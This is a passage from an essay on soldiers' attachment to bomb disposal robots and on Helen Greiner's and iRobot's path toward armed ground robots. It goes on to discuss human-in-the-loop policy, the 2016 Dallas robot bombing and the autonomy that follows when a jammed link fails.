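The most careful research on the subject is Carpenter's (2013) University of Washington dissertation, *The Quiet Professional*. Carpenter interviewed 23 American EOD personnel individually, after they had answered a questionnaire about their background. According to Armstrong's *Emotional attachment to robots could affect outcome on battlefield*, they were 22 men and one woman, from every branch of the military. Carpenter cites Garreau's article as an example of the news stories about soldiers bonding with robots, and wanted to find out how such feelings affected an operator's decisions.

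Nearly everyone began by calling the robot a tool. Several dismissed the idea of attachment, and an Army technician whom Carpenter calls Aaron said that "if we felt anything towards the robot, it would be anger and frustration". His robots lost their radio link and sometimes drove in circles for no reason he could find. But many of the same people called the robot "he" or "she", which they did not do with their other everyday tools. Carpenter named this wavering the Robot Accommodation Dilemma. She found that people spoke of the robot as an extension of the operator, a kind of animal or mascot, or something like another person.

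Seeing the robot as part of oneself fits remote control best, but Greiner's comparison with pets leaves out this view. One soldier called the robot an extension of his hands. Others said they could tell who was driving a robot by the way it moved.

Whether a robot got a name depended on the team. Connor, a 22-year-old sergeant, said his team named every robot it had. Towards the end of their tour, they slept in their truck five or six nights a week with the robot in the centre aisle, and the youngest of them called it Danielle so he would have a woman to cuddle. After a bomb destroyed Danielle, the team voted on names for later robots. Jed, a Navy senior chief, remembered a younger team that named its robots and an older one that never thought of it.

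People had mixed feelings when a robot was lost. Jed was angry that somebody had blown up his robot, partly because he was now one step closer to having to get out of the truck himself. He was also glad that it was the robot and not the team, and he called it a "poor little fella". Ben, an Air Force sergeant, felt some loss but said it was far less than that of seeing a friend wounded. When a bomb destroyed his friend's robot, somebody put up a sign at the base, in the robot's name, to ask the friend why he had killed it.

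Soldiers could also have practical reasons for wanting their old robot back. Brady, an Army sergeant, called his Talon Elly and coaxed it with "C'mon honey" while it worked on explosives. He said he would not really miss a particular robot, since his team had spares. But each had its own quirks, with looser or tighter controls, and after four months with one he did not want to learn another. This cannot fully explain the request at Camp Victory, because if the largest piece left was a camera head, a rebuilt Scooby Doo would have been almost entirely new, with new quirks.

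### Whether attachment makes soldiers hesitate

A bomb disposal robot is useful because a team is willing to lose it. If soldiers became so fond of a robot that they kept it away from a bomb, or took its place, it would be worse than useless. Wood (2026) makes this argument about military AI in general in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*. He thinks soldiers should work with autonomous systems much as handlers work with dogs, learning from long experience when each is likely to go wrong. But handlers can become very attached to their dogs, and a soldier that attached to a machine might value it above a human life. Wood expects that training soldiers to balance trust with detachment will always be a problem.

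His argument is philosophical, and his examples of soldiers' bonds with robots are two anecdotes from Singer's 2009 interview. One is the story of the tears over Scooby Doo. In the other, a soldier ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a disabled robot. That distance is 50 metres in feet, so it was probably an estimate. If the story is true, the soldier risked his life for a machine, but affection is only one possible reason. Jeremy, an Army team leader in Carpenter's study, said technicians sometimes had to walk out to a robot because it had lost its connection, got stuck or become tangled in the line used to set off a charge. A team without a robot might also have to approach the next bomb on foot.

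Participants told Carpenter that danger to the robot did not affect their decisions. Brady said it was much better to send the robot than a person in a bomb suit when nobody knew what pulling on something would do. Rashad, an Army staff sergeant, said soldiers used robots "because they're expendable". These answers are believable because the operator's own safety was at stake. Wade, who called his robot Fido, kept it clean and its batteries charged because if anything happened to it, "it was your turn". Affection and self-interest both led him to look after the robot between missions and send it to the bomb.

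Still, these professionals were reporting on their own judgement, and few people in such a job would admit to putting a teammate at risk for a robot. Carpenter did not observe missions or compare the decisions of attached and unattached operators. She remained worried, telling Armstrong that "if you feel emotionally attached to something, it will affect your decision-making". Her concern was partly about future robots that look more like people or animals. Her interviews do not establish that attachment has this effect, but they cannot rule it out, especially for choices in which no life is obviously at stake. An operator might, for example, spend an extra hour trying to save a favourite robot while a road stays closed.

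Newer research has not settled the question for bomb disposal. *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025) includes an experiment that tests the opposite expectation, that people who hear of robots dying in dangerous work will deny that the robots can understand the harm, and so care about them less. But the robots it describes are imaginary and indistinguishable from humans, so no result could reveal much about attitudes to a tracked machine with an arm.

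Scooby Doo's record counts against the worry that soldiers will hold back robots they are fond of. A team that liked its robot enough to name it sent it to at least 19 explosive devices and recorded each one. This case proves little on its own, because people tell stories about beloved robots that blew up, and a robot that a fond operator held back would never have ended up in iRobot's lobby. But other teams also carried on after losing a robot. *The Hurt Blocker* (Macmillan, 2010) quotes a soldier's report on Gordon, a robot that a roadside bomb destroyed in Iraq in 2007. The report ends by saying that Gordon's replacement, Flash, had arrived "to finish his job".

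## Armed robots, and how Greiner presented military robotics

On 5 June 2006 Greiner argued for military robots on a panel at the Heritage Foundation. Robots "simply provide a way to get dull, dirty and dangerous jobs done", she said, according to *Robotic technology lowers military risks* (2006), a United Press International report. She said the way to deal with suicide bombers was to do things remotely, because a commander who does so is "making a decision to put a robot at risk".

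eWeek recorded a grander claim from the same talk. Robotics would in some ways matter as much as the invention of fire, Greiner said, and in practice it was the difference between "being eaten and having a barbecue". She also described what a commander gained: "You can send in a robot where you used to send in a soldier." iRobot would keep up with the enemy by changing what the robot carried. "As the threat changes, we change the payload," she said.

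Her argument is strongest for bomb disposal, where a person or a robot often has to approach the bomb. But armies also send soldiers to shoot people, and the same sentence applies to that job. She does not discuss weapons in either report. Another speaker, Vladimir Lumelsky of NASA, described robots that would have touch-sensitive skins and would refuse even a direct order if it endangered a human. An armed robot that followed this rule would be useless as a weapon.

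### Fear of robots

Greiner expected people to lose their fear of robots once they owned one. When Knowledge at Wharton asked her in early 2006 whether science fiction made people nervous, she said she didn't really think so. She said people had once worried that computers would take over, and films such as *2001* helped society work through that fear. Then people got their own computers and saw what the machines were bad at. Roomba owners, she said, likewise "see the things it can't do yet".

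The word "yet" limits this argument. Someone who relaxes because a robot vacuum can't do much has learned only about that vacuum, not about a smarter or armed robot. And people who face an opposing military's robot never get to know it as an owner does.

In a November 2014 interview with Gideon Rose, the editor of Foreign Affairs, Greiner said that people called AI the worst existential threat to humans, but "I don't see it". Nothing she had seen "right at this moment" worried her, though she said she would worry if she did see such a technology. She thought the fear drew attention away from real dangers such as global warming, genocide and biological weapons. She also recalled the early 2000s, when Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, was warning that robotics could help to destroy the world. The Wall Street Journal would call iRobot to ask what kind of evil robots it was making,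 and the company would swear that it was making a vacuum, though in those years it was also building the PackBot for the Pentagon.

Greiner based her view of AI on what she had seen by late 2014, and the technology has changed a great deal since. Her later public remarks are mostly about drones and military robots. In a 2015 TEDx talk that Lester described in Defense One, she said people were "a little bit more worried about flying robots" and that she would like to change the conversation. In 2018 and 2019 she spoke about weapons and how robots would perform on a battlefield.

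### From payload to gun mount

Greiner had said she did not believe robots should have the power to decide on their own whether to take a human life, according to an Associated Press profile that the Sun Journal printed in 2005. The profile also reported that people directly controlled all of iRobot's military robots and that none carried a weapon, but that the company was developing the PackBot's ability to carry payloads, possibly including weapons.

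An earlier interview seems to contradict this. In Dataquest's *Queen of Robotics*, from about 2003 or 2004, Greiner says the robots in Afghanistan were equipped with "multiple cameras, sensors and grenade launchers". She says they screened areas so that al-Qaeda fighters hiding in caves could not surprise allied troops. The reporters who watched PackBots search caves and compounds in July 2002 mentioned no such weapon. In June 2007 the Associated Press described a new iRobot machine with a stun gun as the company's first robot able to use force against a person instead of a bomb. The mention of grenade launchers is therefore probably a mistake by Greiner or the magazine, or a reference to equipment that the robot could have carried but did not.

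iRobot was certainly considering weapons by the time of the Heritage talk. Ten days after it, The Dragon's Tales' *IRobot Arming Packbots* (2006), a blog post that reproduces a news report, described talks between iRobot and large defence contractors about an armed PackBot. American troops overseas had asked for one. Joseph Dyer, who ran the military division, said that the company and the Army both held "the strongest belief" that there must be "a man in the loop".

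The first weapon iRobot announced was intended to be non-lethal. On 28 June 2007 the company said it was working with Taser International, whose stun guns police use to disable suspects. iRobot (2007) described a working model, a PackBot Explorer carrying a Taser X26, that would let an operator incapacitate a dangerous suspect from a distance. Jim Rymarcsuk, an iRobot vice president, told the Associated Press that a person made the decisions in every system the company had looked at, and that at the time it had "no plans to take any robot with a lethal-weapon approach to the market". Foster-Miller, a competitor, already offered a Talon that could carry a Taser.

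Less than five months later, on 19 November, The Register (2007) reported that iRobot had signed a memorandum of understanding with Metal Storm, an Australian gunmaker, and had shown a robot with a lethal weapon, a four-barrelled launcher for 40mm grenades. Metal Storm's guns held several rounds in each barrel, one behind another, and fired them electrically. A memorandum of understanding is only an early step towards a product, so Rymarcsuk's statement may have been accurate when he made it, but it soon stopped describing the company's direction.

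iRobot built the Warrior, a much larger relative of the PackBot, for such weapons. Army Technology reported that it weighed 250 pounds (113 kg), could carry 500 pounds (227 kg) and would take a machine gun, 40mm explosive rounds or a Metal Storm gun that fired 16 rounds a second. Greiner, then chairman, presented it as a "multimission platform" for "deploying weapons systems", taking ammunition or water to troops under fire, guarding a perimeter or clearing buildings. In Roosevelt's *iRobot's New Multimission Warrior*, an article for Defense Daily, she said it was "not just a tool soldiers use, but a member of the squad".

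Greiner had promoted an iRobot robot as a carrier of weapons before she left the company. Lester wrote in Defense One that Endeavor Robotics, which took over iRobot's military business, had developed a few armed versions of the PackBot, and that Greiner left before anyone designed them. His account is correct about Endeavor's machines but doesn't cover the iRobot robot that Greiner had promoted earlier.

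The armed Warrior was never used in war. Its best-documented test came after Greiner had left iRobot, when the US Navy tried it at China Lake in the Californian desert. Space War's *Metal Storm Weapons Participate In UGV Live Fire Scenario* (2010) describes a Warrior with a 24-shot grenade launcher firing volleys in a demonstration of crowd control and road clearing. According to Singer (2009), in *Military Robots and the Laws of War*, iRobot also tested a PackBot with a shotgun that could fire rubber bullets, rounds for blowing down doors, and a heavier type that he calls "elephant killer" bullets.

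### A person on the trigger

Greiner gave her fullest account of armed robots to Lester in 2018. She thought they would protect soldiers as the PackBot had protected bomb technicians. She told Defense One that if her son or daughter were in combat, she would rather they did not have to lean out from cover to shoot. Like the others Lester interviewed, she accepted armed robots as long as a person pulled the trigger, even from far away. She objected to robots that decided for themselves whom to kill. She had held that view in 2005 too, and had changed only in how openly she defended armed robots.

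Lester also reported that the Obama administration had imposed a five-year ban on autonomous weapons in 2012 and that the Trump administration had upheld it. There was no such ban. The policy, Defense Department Directive 3000.09 of November 2012, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before troops receive them. The five-year figure probably comes from a routine rule that the department had to renew, cancel or recertify its directives within that time. In November 2018, the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Ground Forces Robotics and Autonomous Systems (RAS) and Artificial Intelligence (AI)* still asked Congress to consider whether the United States should develop fully autonomous weapons for its ground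 forces, a question that a ban would have settled.

The Pentagon reissued the directive in January 2023 and kept the requirement for human judgment. A January 2026 monograph from US Army War College Press urged the Pentagon to rethink human involvement in lethal autonomous weapons and to work out when, where and how it would use them.

Greiner's condition is stricter than this policy, because "appropriate levels" of judgment need not mean that a person approves each shot. A commander might meet the requirement by deciding where and for how long to switch on a weapon that then chooses its own targets. Ellen Purdy, the former head of the Pentagon's ground robot programme, told Defense One that the United States was "never going to put a robot in charge of a life-altering decision", but the directive does not include that guarantee.

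### What the buyer does with the robot

Greiner's condition is about who decides whether to kill. It doesn't limit what that person decides, or prevent a robot sold for one purpose from being used for another.

In the early hours of 8 July 2016, Micah Xavier Johnson was holed up in a community college after shooting several Dallas police officers, five of them fatally. The police had brought in negotiators, but the chief asked for a plan that would put nobody else in Johnson's line of fire. Officers attached a pound of C4 explosive to the arm of a Remotec Andros robot, drove it down the hallway and killed him with the blast. The robot still worked afterwards. It was made by Northrop Grumman, not iRobot, and the police had bought it for bomb disposal. According to Defense One, this was the first time a robot of any kind, including drones, had killed someone on American soil.

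The Dallas case easily meets Greiner's test, because people chose the target, placed the charge and set it off, and no officer had to face Johnson's gun. The police did not need a new payload, because they could place C4 beside a person with the same kind of robot arm used to place it beside a bomb.

Soldiers had improvised armed robots years before. Singer reports that one unit in Iraq put Claymores, mines that fire steel balls in one direction, on its MARCbots, which were built as scouts. When the soldiers suspected an ambush in an alley, they sent a robot in and set off the mine if it found insurgents. Each use destroyed a $5,000 robot.

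Greiner knew that customers would find uses she had not planned. In 2006 she told Knowledge at Wharton that hackers had used a Roomba to act out the video game *Frogger*, in which a frog has to cross a busy road. "Now we don't condone this type of activity," she said, laughing, but she thought it showed what creative people could do when a company made a system open. When Foreign Affairs asked her about terrorists who might pack a hobby drone with explosives, she replied that they could do the same with a car, and nobody concludes that companies should stop selling cars.

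The comparison is a fair defence of the PackBot, which did a great deal of good unrelated to killing, but a weaker defence of the Warrior, because iRobot designed that robot to carry guns and Greiner listed them among its uses. A maker also keeps some control over how its robots are used, since it chooses which weapons to build mounts for and which customers to supply, though it cannot control what a police department tapes to a robot's arm.

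### Whether safer soldiers make force easier

In her example of a son or daughter, Greiner assumes that somebody has to take the shot. Critics of armed robots worry that people will shoot more often, or start more wars, if doing so doesn't endanger anyone on their own side.

Singer cites research by the Army psychologist Dave Grossman, who found that distance makes killing easier for individual soldiers and atrocities more likely. Keith Shurtleff, an Army chaplain who taught ethics, feared that soldiers who saw the enemy as "blips on a screen" would lose the restraint that the horror of war provides. An officer who ran a Predator drone operation noticed that its operators could easily forget there were real people at the other end.

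Dyer replied that distance also gives the operator time. AZoRobotics' *Military Robotics Giant iRobot's CEO Discusses on Deploying Armed Robots* (2019) summarises his argument as iRobot's chief operating officer. Someone controlling an armed robot, he says, can see the battlefield better and study the situation before firing, and so need not shoot an innocent person in haste. "A robot can shoot second" is a shorter version that Strange Horizons credits to him.

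This is a good argument, and Singer, who takes the dangers seriously, supplies much of the support for it. A soldier who bursts into a dark room has a fraction of a second to tell a fighter from a civilian, and a mistake either way can be fatal. A robot can enter the same room and hold its fire until somebody shoots at it. One soldier said he could read a name tag at 300 to 400 metres through the cameras of SWORDS, Foster-Miller's armed version of the Talon. Marc Garlasco of Human Rights Watch made a similar point about the 2006 Lebanon war, in which Israeli drones could watch a target for minutes or hours before striking.

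But operators who have time to judge may still judge badly. The Dallas police could have kept their robot waiting in the hallway without risk to an officer, a choice that officers at the door would not have had. They used it to deliver a bomb instead. Whether they should have waited depends on how dangerous Johnson still was to others.

Dyer's argument also doesn't settle whether robots make governments more willing to go to war. AZoRobotics mentions critics who say that robot soldiers lower the barriers to war and could set off an arms race. The Kosovo war of 1999 offers evidence for both sides. NATO kept its pilots above 15,000 feet (4,600 metres) to protect them, and from that height they bombed a refugee convoy they mistook for Serbian tanks. Singer argues that an uncrewed aircraft could have flown lower and seen the mistake. But NATO also fought the war while taking great care not to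 lose its own people, and the critics fear that robots will make such wars common.

This worry seems small for the robots of Greiner's years at iRobot. By Singer's count, about 12,000 ground robots were in Iraq by the end of 2008, and the war still killed American soldiers, so no president could have thought it risk-free. A bomb disposal robot also gives a government little reason to start a war. The objection becomes stronger as armed machines replace more of the infantry, and Greiner's published remarks do not answer it.

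### When the link fails

A person can fire a robot's weapon only while in contact with the robot. In 2007 John Pike, a defence analyst, told the Associated Press that there was not yet any question of whose finger was on the trigger, because "as soon as you let go of the joystick, the robot just sits there". He expected that to change as ground robots gained autonomy. In 2009 Singer thought that policymakers and the technology were already pushing people out of the loop.

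Xconomy's *After Departing CyPhy, Helen Greiner to Help U.S. Army in Robotics* reports that the Army swore Greiner in as a "highly qualified expert" on robotics and AI in June 2018, under a programme that brings in outside specialists for up to six years. In her post announcing the job, she wrote that the military credited iRobot's robots with saving hundreds of soldiers' lives, where the earlier figure had been dozens. NDIA's *2019 Robotics Capabilities Conference & Exhibition* (2019) places her in the office of the Army's acquisition chief. By October 2021 she was running Tertill, which makes a weeding robot for gardens, according to Imagination in Action's *Robots and our future with them* (2021).

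*Military Robot Development*, Greiner's slides for that 2019 conference, is franker about the robots' weaknesses than her earlier interviews. The slides list "no 'common sense'" among the downsides of battlefield robots and say that there had "better be darn good reasons" to use one. Her reasons include that a robot can get closer, check for non-combatants, "shoot second" and leave time for a commander to sign off. She also predicts that an enemy will disrupt communications and that robots will become more autonomous as a result. That August she again called for more autonomy to withstand attacks on sensors and data links, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Army robotics expert urges industry to get involved with unmanned enabling technologies* (2019).

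Those two ideas conflict, because a commander cannot approve a shot over a dead link. One solution is to let the robot drive itself home but never fire without permission. Singer proposed a rule of this kind, under which autonomous robots could use only non-lethal weapons unless a person authorised lethal ones. Another solution is optical fibre, which the PackBots sent to Iraq in 2003 carried. An enemy can't jam the cable, though they can cut it. Greiner does not say in her slides which functions should become autonomous, but she recommends software that points out items of interest and a turret that tracks by itself. The person would then approve a target that the machine had found.

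Bruce Jette, who headed Greiner's office and had taken the first PackBots to Afghanistan as a colonel, wanted to go much further. In October 2019, according to Field (2019), in *Top US Army official*, he envisioned systems that would classify threats, select targets and fire artillery with no human involvement. Greiner had told Lester a year earlier that such decisions belonged to people. Jette's view shows that hers was not settled Army doctrine, though working in his office does not mean that she had changed her mind.

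So far, armed ground robots have mostly stayed within the limit Greiner set. The US Army's experimental ORIGIN vehicle can carry a heavy machine gun on a remotely operated mount, according to the Army's *Human-Machine Integration*. In July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Separate Assault Brigade said it had taken Russian prisoners using only aerial drones and ground robots loaded with explosives, while its own soldiers stayed at a distance. Around the start of 2026 Ukrainian troops described a robot with a machine gun that had held a position for about six weeks. People operated these machines. The capture of the prisoners is a good example of Dyer's point, since a robot that loses nothing by waiting can give an enemy time to surrender.

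To cope with jamming, some attack drones in Ukraine already carry software that keeps following a target after the radio link fails, once an operator has selected it. In her slides, Greiner answers the worry that robots lack common sense by noting that missiles have none either, and should be used appropriately. Such a drone is much like a missile, and it meets her standard because a person chose the target. But if a civilian walks into view in the last few seconds, after the link fails, nobody can call off the attack.
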